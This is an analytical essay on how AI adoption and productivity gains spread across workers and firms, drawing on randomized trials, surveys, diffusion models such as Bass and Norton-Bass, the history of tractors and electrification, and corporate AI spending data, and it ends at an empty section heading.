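Some evidence suggests that people other than the obvious enthusiasts have the most to gain from AI. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents as an AI assistant was introduced in stages. Access to the assistant raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in speed and quality, while the most experienced and skilled became slightly faster but did slightly lower-quality work.

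*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes a similar pattern in its review of trials in software and medicine. In one experiment, programmers hired online finished a standard task 56% faster with an AI assistant, and less experienced programmers gained more. AI scribes, which listen to an appointment and draft the record, saved the most time for doctors who were slow at writing up their notes and very little for efficient note-takers.

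If beginners are slow to take up AI on their own, early results from experienced users will understate what everyone else would gain. The customer-support study doesn't show whether beginners adopt more slowly, because the agents did not choose when they got the assistant. For the same reason, its 15% gain is a better estimate for the average agent than a survey of volunteers would give.

### Who takes up AI by choice

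METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also answered three questions about how much AI multiplied the value of their work, which excludes time saved on tasks that hardly mattered, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Those who used AI more, and those with more experience with AI tools, reported larger gains in value.

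That looks like selection on gains. It could equally mean that practice makes people better at using AI, in which case beginners would catch up, or that enthusiasts overrate AI. The survey offers some support for the last possibility. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample probably leans toward people with strong views about AI.

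The evidence from doctors is different because researchers could measure the time they saved. Lobentanzer describes a UCLA trial in which 238 physicians in 14 specialties either worked as usual or received one of two AI scribes. Those with a scribe used it in only about a third of visits, and roughly 15% never used it. One scribe cut the time spent on notes by 9.5%, while the other had no clear effect. A free tool that is already installed evidently still takes work, such as checking the draft for mistakes.

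In a separate study of 252 physicians, 86.5% thought that a scribe had reduced the time they spent on records, but those who thought so were no more likely to have saved time. People who can't tell whether they are gaining can't reliably adopt in order of how much they gain. Their mistakes, like random differences in cost, spread large and small gains across early and later adopters. Early adopters then resemble later ones more closely than the threshold model implies, so their results are a better basis for a forecast.

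### The developers who would not work without AI

METR has the most detailed evidence on what happens when people who expect large gains leave a study. Its first trial, from early 2025, is now mainly of historical interest. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20% of their time.

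METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it the following February. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes data from more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial. The developers again described each task before learning whether they could use AI on it.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
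|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals for the second trial include zero effect. METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than estimated, because some developers and tasks were missing from the trial. A growing share of developers said they did not want to do half their work without AI, which made it harder to recruit and keep them. Between 30% and 50% of those METR surveyed said they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

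Suppose, for example, that five of ten developers save 30% of their time with AI and the other five save 5%. The true average is 17.5%. If three of the first five refuse to take part, the average among the remaining seven falls to about 12%. If the two remaining developers from the first group save 50% on half of their tasks and 10% on the rest, and submit only the tasks where they save 10%, the measured average falls to about 6%, even though every measurement is correct and METR assigned the tasks at random.

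Randomly assigning tasks makes the comparison fair for the tasks developers submit, but the comparison still leaves out the ones they withhold. Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks. If the unfinished tasks were the slowest, leaving them out makes work without AI look faster than it was.

Other problems make the size of the bias uncertain. METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away some developers for reasons other than their opinion of AI. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks refusals and withheld tasks affected a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the bias. It calls its estimates a likely lower bound and its data "very weak evidence" for how much AI's effect has grown since early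 2025.

A blogger who writes as TFD tested whether the developers could tell in advance where AI would help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reports a time saving of 6% across METR's public dataset. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a large difference, so the gap is probably somewhat exaggerated. TFD also estimated a saving of about 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the best cases in the data. This guess is deliberately generous, and nobody can check it against the tasks that developers never submitted.

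The refusals show that METR's figures are probably too low for developers as a whole, but not that later adopters will gain more. The developers who refused were among the most active users of AI, and if they judged their own gains correctly, they are early adopters with large gains, which fits the pessimistic argument. They may have misjudged, since the developers in the first trial were badly wrong about their own gains. The less keen developers who stayed may be closer to the next wave of adopters, and their measured savings are small.

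METR's later estimates avoid some of these problems but measure different things. METR researcher Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If that code is as good and as concise as before, every economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with the modelling. Anthropic's staff are also among the earliest adopters, so the estimate is weak evidence about a typical firm.

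METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot, reported at the end of that November, in which everyone did the same task, so nobody could hold back the tasks where AI helps most. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program for training a model, using one of two Anthropic models that METR assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older one, Opus 4.6, achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because everyone had AI, the pilot did not measure the gain over working without it, which a firm that has not adopted AI would need to know.

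### When gains and costs rise together

Early results overstate later gains in some cases and understate them in others, and a single condition separates the two. Let *σ_G* be the standard deviation of gains across firms, *σ_C* the standard deviation of their own costs, and *ρ* (rho) the correlation between gains and costs. Firms adopt in order of gain minus cost. If a firm is $1 ahead of another in that order, its gain is higher on average by

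$$\frac{\sigma_G^2-\rho\,\sigma_G\sigma_C}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_C^2-2\rho\,\sigma_G\sigma_C}$$

This formula is exact when gains and costs follow a joint bell curve and a good approximation in many other cases. The denominator is positive unless gains and costs always rise and fall by the same amount, so the sign depends on the numerator. Early adopters gain more than later ones if *ρ* is below *σ_G*/*σ_C*, and less if it is above.

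| Correlation of gains and costs | Costs vary half as much as gains | Costs vary equally | Costs vary twice as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | 0.50 | −0.33 |

A correlation can't exceed 1, so later adopters gain more only if costs vary more than gains and the two are strongly correlated, which is a demanding condition.

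Later adopters can gain more than early ones if the people with the most to gain also face the highest costs of adopting. Suri's estimates for Kenya fit this pattern, since the farmers with the most to gain lived furthest from the shops. Among software developers the pattern may well be reversed, because the practice that makes AI easier to use probably also makes it more useful. It could hold for new customer-support agents, whose inexperience gives them the most to gain from AI but might also make them slow to find a good tool and learn to use it. An employer who installs the tool and trains everyone removes that cost, so the agents with the most to gain no longer have to adopt last.

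## How the ceiling moves when the technology improves

A price cut or a better version of an AI tool raises the ceiling on adoption, because the tool becomes worthwhile for some firms that would never have bought the earlier version. A curve fitted to adoption of the earlier version leaves these firms out, however good the data. Similarly, when an employer installs an AI tool for its staff, some of the people who then use it would never have adopted it on their own.

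### Price, quality and the cost of changing

The threshold model shows how far the ceiling can move. Suppose a firm gains *Qv* a year from a technology, where *Q* is the technology's quality and *v* is how much that firm has to gain from it. The firm pays a price *P* and also bears a cost *c* for training and reorganizing, which for simplicity is the same everywhere. It adopts if *Qv* is more than *P* + *c*. The ceiling is the share of firms that pass this test, and it changes whenever price or quality does:

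$$m(t)=1-G\left(\frac{P(t)+c}{Q(t)}\right)$$

Here *G*(*x*) is the share of firms whose *v* is below *x*. The table assumes that *v* is spread evenly between 0 and 10, in thousands of dollars a year. Gains are before costs.

| Version | Price | Cost of reorganizing | Quality | Ceiling | Average gain of the firms it brings in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 3 | 1 | 50% | 7.5 |
| Free | 0 | 3 | 1 | 70% | 4 |
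| Easier to install | 2 | 1 | 1 | 70% | 4 |
| Twice as good | 2 | 3 | 2 | 75% | 7.5 |

Making the technology free raises the ceiling by only 20 points, because firms still have to reorganize. A thirteenfold price cut takes it to 68%, and a second cut of the same size would add less than two points.

The gains of the firms that join also depend on whether the technology gets better or cheaper. If it becomes free, the newcomers gain 4 on average, about half as much as the original adopters. If its quality doubles instead, they gain 7.5 on average, the same as the original adopters gained from the old version. (The match is exact because *v* is evenly spread.) A forecaster who assumed that later adopters would gain as much as early ones would then be right about the newcomers, but only because the product had changed. The forecast would still be too low overall, because the original adopters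 now gain 15.

A forecaster can put the moving ceiling into the logistic growth equation by replacing *L* with *m*(*t*):

$$\frac{dy}{dt}=ky\left(1-\frac{y}{m(t)}\right)$$

Suppose adoption stands at 40%, the speed *k* is 0.8 a year and the ceiling is 50%. Adoption is growing by 6.4 points a year, and that growth is slowing. If a better version then lifts the ceiling to 75%, growth jumps to 14.9 points a year and the flattening curve steepens again.

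The usual way of adding prices to the Bass model doesn't allow for this. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, describe an extension that Bass and others published in 1994:

$$\frac{f(t)}{1-F(t)}=(p+qF(t))\,x(t)$$

The term *x*(*t*) depends on how fast the price is changing, and it speeds up or slows down adoption by those who haven't yet adopted. But the curve still ends at the same *m*, so in the extension a price cut only brings forward purchases that buyers would have made anyway. That is reasonable for refrigerators, which nearly every household buys in the end, but not for a technology that many firms can't yet use profitably.

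Falling prices can also keep adoption well below the current ceiling, because buyers wait. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems*, in which the Bass model missed by 47%, also tested a model in which households weigh only the costs and benefits of installing now, which missed by 43%. The version that also lets households consider waiting missed by 16%. Firms have little reason to delay a monthly AI subscription, but they can't recover what they spend on connecting AI to their records, so they may wait if they expect next year's version to make that work unnecessary.

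### A ceiling for each generation

Many products improve in distinct generations, as mobile networks and memory chips do. Norton and Bass (1987), in *A Diffusion Theory Model of Adoption and Substitution for Successive Generations*, extended the Bass model to cover them. Each generation has its own ceiling, and it also takes users from the one before. For two generations, with the new one launched at time *τ* (tau), the numbers of users are

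$$N_{\text{old}}=m_1F(t)\,[1-F(t-\tau)]$$

$$N_{\text{new}}=F(t-\tau)\,[m_2+m_1F(t)]$$

*F* is the ordinary Bass curve. The old version would have reached *m*₁ users, but it loses a growing share of them after the new version goes on sale at time *τ*. The new version gains those users and also attracts *m*₂ people who would never have bought the old one. Together, the two versions have *m*₁*F*(*t*) + *m*₂*F*(*t* − *τ*) users, so the combined ceiling is *m*₁ + *m*₂. The full model also counts how often each user buys.

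The next table uses the average values of *p* and *q* from past products, 0.03 and 0.38. Each version has a ceiling of 30% of firms, and the new one arrives in year 8.

| Year | Use the old version | Use the new version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7% | 0% | 7% |
| 8 | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| 12 | 21% | 13% | 34% |
| 16 | 10% | 39% | 49% |
| 20 | 3% | 54% | 57% |

In year 8, a forecaster with perfect data would put the ceiling at 30%. That estimate would be correct for the product on sale, and it would look secure because new adoptions peaked almost two years earlier. Yet 57% of firms are users by year 20. The Norton-Bass model can describe this sequence afterward, but nobody has the data to estimate *m*₂ or *τ* before the improved product launches.

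Sales of the new version are also a poor guide to how many new adopters it attracts. *A Generalized Norton–Bass Model for Multigeneration Diffusion* (2012) points out that the original equations don't separate people who upgrade from people who skip the old version and start with the new one. Only the second group adds to the number of adopters. Millions of existing subscribers can switch to a new AI model within weeks without changing the share of firms that use AI.

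### Is a single logistic biased for AI?

Barr (2026), in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)*, argues that a single logistic curve has a "low ceiling bias" when applied to AI, because new capabilities keep raising a ceiling that the curve holds fixed. Barr instead adds together three logistic curves, one each for older machine learning, generative AI and agents, and autonomous systems. The sum describes one firm's progress with AI on a scale from 0 to 10.

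The three curves level off at 4, 3.5 and 2.5 points and reach their midpoints after 18, 36 and 60 months. After two years the firm scores 3.65, and all but 0.02 of that comes from older machine learning. A logistic fitted to those two years would level off at about 4, though the score eventually reaches 10. Autonomous systems contribute only about 0.00002 of a point then, so no method could detect them in the data.

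The arithmetic is right, but Barr assumes that the later curves exist and fixes the total of 10 in advance. Barr cites the history of electricity and computing in support but doesn't fit the three curves to any adoption data. The old Census series gives somewhat better support, because its speedup around August 2024 doesn't fit a single logistic curve but could fit overlapping ones. But the same pattern also appears if capabilities stay constant and some industries adopt faster than others. Barr gives a good reason to distrust a low ceiling for AI, but no basis for deciding how much higher it should be.

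Barr also proposes a formula for how each industry's ceiling rises with AI's scores on a set of benchmarks. The same improvement in scores raises the ceiling more than three times as much in health care as in construction, relative to each industry's starting ceiling. This difference comes from experts' judgments of how many more tasks AI could do in each industry in 2024 than in 2020. The formula also caps the total rise at 35%, so it would underestimate a change as large as the one on American farms.

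### The tractor that could not grow corn

Tractors became popular in the United States with the Fordson, which Ford introduced in 1917. *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* (Gross, 2017) traces the spread of tractors through about a thousand Midwestern counties. The Fordson was small and cheap and could pull existing plows and grain combines, but it sat too low to drive through growing corn without destroying the crop. A 1922 study found that tractors of this type could do 77% of the field operations for common grains but only 38% for row crops such as corn.

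A corn farmer needed four to six horses for the jobs that early tractors couldn't do, and five or six horses could run the whole farm. Buying a tractor therefore saved a horse or two at most. Gross concludes that these tractors could not have replaced horses on corn farms at any price. In the formula for the ceiling, *Q* was so low for corn farmers that cutting *P* to zero would not have helped.

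International Harvester began selling the Farmall in 1925. It had high clearance and adjustable wheels, so a farmer could use it for plowing, cultivating and harvesting almost any crop. Competitors copied it, and over 85% of the tractors that the main manufacturers built between 1933 and 1940 were general-purpose.

Tractor adoption followed improvements in the machines. Between 1925 and 1930, it rose by 0.4 percentage points more for each additional percentage point of a county's farmland planted with wheat, and it didn't vary with the share planted with corn. The pattern reversed from 1930 to 1940, when the share of Iowa farms with a tractor rose from 29.4% to 55.3%. In the 1940s the hay-growing counties caught up, partly because the war had drawn workers off the farms, and adoption moved toward a ceiling of around 90% in every Midwestern state.

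Gross doubts some historians' alternative explanation, that New Deal loans and price supports let corn farmers afford tractors in the 1930s. Farmers in the Dakotas had led tractor adoption in the 1920s despite terrible finances, and the pattern holds after controlling for farm size, debt and relief spending. In the 1940 farm census, farms with tractors in wheat counties were also much more likely to have one built before 1930, while those in corn counties were much more likely to have one built after 1935.

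A logistic curve fitted to tractor adoption in the Dakotas and Kansas in the 1920s would not have predicted the later growth in the Corn Belt. Manufacturers didn't foresee it either. In 1921 International Harvester's executives voted to stop funding the project that led to the Farmall, and it survived on special money from the company's president. However, people who studied farm work could see how large the market on corn farms might be. One observer wrote in 1922 that only about 6% of farms in six Corn Belt states had tractors, at a time when corn covered about 40% of the country's field-crop acreage. Such observers could estimate the new ceiling, but not when, or whether, someone would build a tractor suited to corn.

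In *The AI revolution is running ahead of the workplace*, Rinehart (2026) writes that AI is "in its Wheat Belt stage", useful for narrow kinds of work but not yet for the economy at large. Rinehart concludes that what happens next depends less on the models than on whether firms can rebuild their work around them. The tractor is odd evidence for this, since in Gross's account corn farmers were waiting for a better machine. Electricity is a better example, because its adoption depended on users reorganizing their work.

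### Factories, computers and the J-curve

Electric power stations opened in American cities in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. Their share took about two more decades to reach half. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 essay comparing the dynamo with the computer. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. Owners who replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts saved little. The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, in lighter single-story buildings. Few owners would tear down a working factory for this, so many waited until the old one wore out.

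Economists call the new layout, the retraining and the redesigned procedures complementary investment, since the technology is worth much less without them. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson based their theory of the J-curve on the fact that official statistics miss most of this investment. Suppose a firm with a constant staff of 100 produces $10 million a year. It buys an AI system and assigns ten workers to redesign its procedures for two years. Output falls to $9 million, so measured productivity drops by 10%, although the ten workers are building something valuable. Afterward output rises to $11.5 million, and measured productivity is 15% above its starting level. This 15% gain overstates the technology's contribution, because part of it is a return on the redesign work. Barr reports their estimate that American productivity in 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure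 when such investments are included.

Early results understate what the same firms will gain later, because of the J-curve, and overstate what other firms will gain, because of selection on gains. These errors may not cancel. Some early losses are also real, such as those at the old factories that McElheran and colleagues studied, where managers dropped practices that had worked.

*Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Elsie Peng's estimate of how long the dip lasted for computers. Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs, compared industries over time and found a modest drag on productivity for the first four years. Statistically significant gains appeared only after eight years, and the effect peaked at about 0.6 percentage points in year 12. Each dollar spent on hardware required at least $1.70 for software, data and reorganization. For a firm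 with costs in that proportion, free hardware would have cut the total bill by at most 37%.

The industries that gained most from computers were those that spent the most on redesigning their work, not the earliest adopters or the biggest buyers of hardware. This is a problem for forecasts based on early adopters, because a forecaster looking at the first few years of data would not have picked out the firms that got the best results.

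If ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 corresponds to the arrival of the personal computer in 1981, the same timetable would put significant gains from AI around 2030 and the peak around 2034. I would not rely on those dates, especially for investing, because they come from one technology and depend on the choice of starting year. AI's gains could come sooner because it has been getting cheaper from the start, whereas computer components stayed expensive throughout the 1980s, which was one cause of the delay. But firms' spending on reorganization seems to be growing more slowly than it did in the 1990s, which could delay the gains, though official statistics may miss some of that spending.

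There is a little direct evidence of a J-curve for AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* used a language model to score the annual reports of large American companies from 2016 to 2025 on how deeply they had adopted AI. Profit margins followed a J-curve as firms moved from no adoption to deep adoption, but revenue per employee showed no significant difference. The researchers describe this pattern without claiming that AI caused it. More profitable companies may have more money to spend on AI, or more to say about it in their reports.

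### Thirteen times cheaper each year

The price of AI has fallen faster than that of any technology in these historical examples. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put this at six times the pace for computing power and 54 times the pace for electricity in the century to 1973.

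In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, a newer model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, a 750-fold fall in price. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold, so this test is a poor basis for extrapolation.

Cheaper AI matters most for uses that consume a lot of it, such as agents that work for hours or software that reads every document a company receives. Some of these were too expensive for almost anyone in 2024. A lower price changes little for a firm that would only use AI to draft emails, because the subscription was already a small cost. The benchmarks use questions with definite answers, so the estimate doesn't show how fast the cost of a finished piece of office work is falling.

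The trend implies that the cost of a given score fell roughly ninefold from November 2025 to early October 2026. Over the same months, the share of American firms using AI rose by about two-fifths. Adoption grew fast for a business technology, but that growth would be surprisingly slow if price had been the main obstacle for most firms.

The quality of AI work is also improving, though unevenly. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested the strongest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI, along with four other models, on tasks drawn from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. But two of Anthropic's models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center.

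### Do organizations set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly but argue that human and organizational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They are launching a nonprofit to study these bottlenecks, so they have a stake in the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor made a longer case for treating AI like earlier general-purpose technologies in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025).

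Kapoor and colleagues' main example is medicine. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but a new drug still has to go through clinical trials, which take years because of regulation and the need to check safety. Better models won't shorten the trials by themselves. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat such limits as permanent, and want researchers to ask how institutions could make testing faster. In terms of the formula for the ceiling, they are saying that *c* now matters more than *P* or *Q*, and that people can change it.

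The opposing view, which they attribute to many AI company leaders, is that sufficiently capable AI will remove the bottlenecks itself. This view has some merit. If an agent can clean up a firm's records, connect its software and train its staff, then a rise in *Q* also lowers *c*. A slow-moving firm might adopt late and still reorganize quickly.

Kapoor and colleagues give a reason to think that AI can't yet reorganize a company, which is a very open-ended task. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had produced.

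But the same evidence weakens the claim that organizations are the main constraint. Where AI can already do the work, as in much of customer support, a firm that doesn't adopt it is probably held back by its own procedures, and the cost of changing them sets the ceiling. If AI can't yet do the work well enough, the firm is like an Iowa corn farmer in 1922, and reorganizing would not make the purchase worthwhile. A model that became reliable at open-ended work would abruptly raise the ceiling for those firms, and earlier adoption figures would not show that the rise was coming.

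## From the share of firms using AI to the share of the economy affected

The ceiling in each of these models is a share of firms. If every firm in a country used AI only to draft one email a month, adoption would be 100% but the economy would hardly change. To estimate the effect on output from the number of adopters, a forecaster also needs the intensity of use, which is how much each adopter uses AI, measured in hours, tasks or spending.

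### Arrival and intensity

Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri drew this distinction for whole countries in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018). They followed major technologies over two centuries and described each country's diffusion curve with two numbers. The first is the adoption lag, the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in the country. The second is how intensively the country uses the technology after that. A longer lag shifts the curve to the right, and lower intensity shifts it down. Two countries could install their first telephones in the same year, yet one could end up with a line in every home and the other with one line per village.

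Comin and Mestieri found that the gap between rich and poor countries has narrowed in how long they take to adopt new technologies but widened in how intensively they use them. They estimate that this widening gap accounts for the divergence of incomes in the twentieth century.

The distinction between arrival and intensity suits AI, though firms may not behave like countries. AI is so easy to try that anyone with a web browser can test a chatbot in an afternoon, so a firm can become an adopter long before it changes how it works. The share of firms using AI can't pass 100%, but intensity has no natural maximum, and a firm that already uses AI can use a hundred times as much.

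### Three shares and a gain

The share of an economy's work that AI affects, *S*, is a product of three other shares:

$$S=A\times W\times H$$

*A* is the employment-weighted adoption rate, the share of all jobs that are in firms using AI. *W* is the share of workers in those firms who use AI themselves, and *H* is the share of those workers' hours in which they use it. If AI raises productivity in those hours by a fraction *g*, output per hour across the economy rises by about *S* × *g*.

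Suppose 40% of jobs are in adopting firms, half the workers there use AI, and they use it for a tenth of their hours. AI then affects 2% of the economy's work. If it makes that work 20% more productive, the economy gains 0.4%. A forecaster who multiplied the 40% adoption rate by the 20% productivity gain would get 8%, twenty times too high.

Economists would also weight the hours by pay, since an hour of a highly paid worker's time usually adds more to output. If AI users earn 50% more per hour than the average worker, 5% of hours is 7.5% of the wage bill.

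The best American evidence on *A* is *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses firms' individual answers to extra questions in the BTOS. The 18% of firms that used AI around the end of 2025 provided 32% of jobs. Between 50 and 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used AI.

The two rates can also grow at different speeds. *AI Adoption in America*, by McElheran, Li and colleagues, reports that fewer than 6% of firms used AI in 2018, but that these firms provided just over 18% of jobs. Since then the share of firms has at least tripled, while the share of jobs has not quite doubled, because most of the new adopters were small. The comparison is rough, since the 2018 survey asked about five specific technologies, including automated guided vehicles.

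### How deep the use goes

In the Census data, 57% of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions. Sales and marketing was the most common function, at 52% of users, followed by strategy and business development at 45% and IT at 41%.

The survey also found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, which provide 41% of jobs. That share of firms is higher than the share reporting AI in a business function, so at least 5% of all firms must have workers who use AI even though the firm reports none in any function. The true figure is higher because some firms use AI in a business function while no worker uses it for a task. Writing, analyzing documents and searching for information were the most common generative AI tasks, and 65% of firms reported three tasks or fewer.

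Two-thirds of users said AI only helped people with their tasks, and 2% reported cutting jobs because of it. Firms that used AI more broadly tended to perform better commercially, though successful firms may simply have more money and time for new software. Firms that used it in more functions or invested more in it were also more likely to report job cuts. Use by individual workers had no significant link with cuts once the researchers accounted for the number of functions and the investment.

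These figures are hard to reconcile with what workers report. The ONS, the UK's statistical office, cites research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in which 43% of American workers used generative AI for their job in early 2026, compared with about 36% in the UK. But if only 41% of employees work in firms where anyone uses AI for a task, the share who use it themselves must be below 41%, because few firms have every employee using it. The BTOS leaves out government and farms, which explains some of the conflict. The person who fills in a firm's questionnaire may also not know that colleagues use chatbots on their own.

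A forecaster can avoid the conflict by using the workers' figure, 43%, in place of *A* × *W*. The 43% already counts individual users, so it needs no adjustment for firm size.

### A worked example

The remaining share, *H*, is the hardest to measure. Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about their own AI use. More than two-thirds used AI in a typical week, but their use averaged only 1.5 hours, or just under 4% of a 40-hour week.

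Executives don't represent all workers well, and other workers report using AI more. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, the economists who run the Real-Time Population Survey, estimated that workers used generative AI in 5.7% of all American work hours in August 2025, up from 4.1% in November 2024. That figure covers both users and non-users, so it is a direct estimate of *S*. It implies that the average user spent very roughly a seventh of the working week using AI, nearly four times as much as the executives.

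Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) collects estimates of the gain, *g*, from studies of particular jobs. Marketing output rose by 50%, software developers gained 26% and customer-support agents 14 to 15%. Gains are smaller on tasks that need deeper reasoning. The table combines these gains with the two estimates of hours.

| | Using executives' hours | Using workers' hours |
|---|---|---|
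| Workers who use AI | 43% | included below |
| Share of their hours | 3.75% | included below |
| Share of all work affected | 1.6% | 5.7% |
| Economy's gain if *g* is 15% | 0.24% | 0.86% |
| Economy's gain if *g* is 26% | 0.42% | 1.5% |

Even the highest figure is well below the 26% gain in the study it comes from. The range is also wide, mostly because of the uncertainty about hours.

The gain has to be measured over the same kind of hours it is multiplied by. In the customer-support study, problems solved per hour rose 15% across all the hours when agents had the assistant available, including time when they ignored it. If they used it in half their hours, the gain in those hours was about 30%. Multiplying 15% by hours of active use therefore understates the effect. Multiplying it by the share of workers who use AI gives 6.5%, which is surely too high, because most workers don't have a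 tool built around their job.

Bick, Blandin and Deming also asked workers how much time AI saved them. The reported savings added up to 1.6% of all work hours, or about 28% of the time spent using AI, which is close to the result for software development. But people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them, as METR's first trial of software developers showed.

### What managers report

Gains of this size help explain why nine in ten of the executives in Yotzov's survey saw no effect on productivity over the past three years. The survey measured productivity as sales per employee, which can move by several percent in a year for ordinary reasons, so executives could not have picked out a half-percent gain from AI.

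The same executives expect a 1.4% productivity gain over the next three years, with output rising 0.8% and employment falling 0.7%, so about half the gain would come from employing fewer people. The fall in employment would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries by 2028. American executives expect a larger productivity gain of 2.25%. American employees, answering the same questions, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

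Hardly any of the expected gain can come from new adopters. About 69% of the firms used AI at the time of the survey, and 75% of executives expected theirs to use it within three years. If the average gain per adopter stayed the same, the new adopters would raise the total gain by less than a tenth. The executives are therefore forecasting deeper use or larger gains per hour. With *g* at 15%, a gain of 1.4% would require AI in about 9% of all work hours, and the American forecast would require it in 15% of hours. Both are big increases from 5.7%, but neither would require an unprecedented technology.

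The UK government's 2026 survey also found widespread but shallow use. According to Ingham, firms mostly use simple tools, particularly for generating text, and 81% of businesses that use AI or plan to use it do so for administration. Half of adopters reported a modest rise in productivity. On costs, 24% reported a reduction, 9% an increase, and 64% no immediate effect.

Only 14% of businesses called AI tools highly or critically important to their operations. This is probably 14% of the businesses that use AI. Since 32% of UK businesses use it, AI would then be that important to about 4.5% of all businesses. If the figure instead covers all businesses, AI is that important to over 40% of those that use it.

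British adopters were more positive about productivity than the executives in Yotzov's survey, only about one in ten of whom reported any effect. The British survey asked only adopters about productivity, and a manager who notices that staff write reports faster can truthfully say that productivity rose, even if sales per employee did not.

### One percent of the customers

Spending shows how unevenly firms use AI. The most detailed figures come from Ramp, the corporate card company whose share of customers paying for AI is far above the Census rate. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports what Ramp's customers spent on AI in October 2026.

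| Firms on Ramp | Median spending per employee, per month | Change from September |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of spenders | $10,200 | up 9% |
| Top 10% | $801 | roughly flat |
| Median firm | $16.32 | up $0.93 |

The top 1% of firms spend about 625 times as much per employee as the median firm. That is more than $120,000 per employee a year, as much as many professionals earn. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, also reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue.

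New adopters therefore add almost nothing to total spending. At October's adoption rate, 568 of 1,000 equally sized Ramp customers would pay for AI. If the other 432 all started paying what the median firm pays, adoption would reach 100%, but together they would spend only about 70% of what a single firm in the top 1% spends.

Use is uneven within firms too. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) draws on the filing Anthropic made before its planned stock market listing. On Anthropic's business plan, people who didn't use its coding agent, Claude Code, spent under $75 a month on average. The top 5% of Claude Code users spent roughly 20 times as much.

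Kharazian describes the top 1% of spenders as largely venture-backed firms in technology, finance and technical services, and engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Xu (许) points out in *AI交易裂缝扩大*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that some of the money is circular, because investors in the coding company Cursor also invest in Anthropic, and Cursor spends heavily on Anthropic's models. If venture capital became scarce, many of the biggest customers would probably cut back at the same time.

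Xu also gives a lower estimate of concentration at Anthropic. The data firm YipitData estimates that the top 1% of Anthropic's customers provided 46% of its revenue in August 2026, up from 25% a year earlier. Ramp's 80% figure is for the top 1% of a group of businesses that includes many that buy nothing from Anthropic, so the two figures needn't match. Still, the 80% is better read as describing Ramp's customers than the whole market.

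### Spending stalls while use grows

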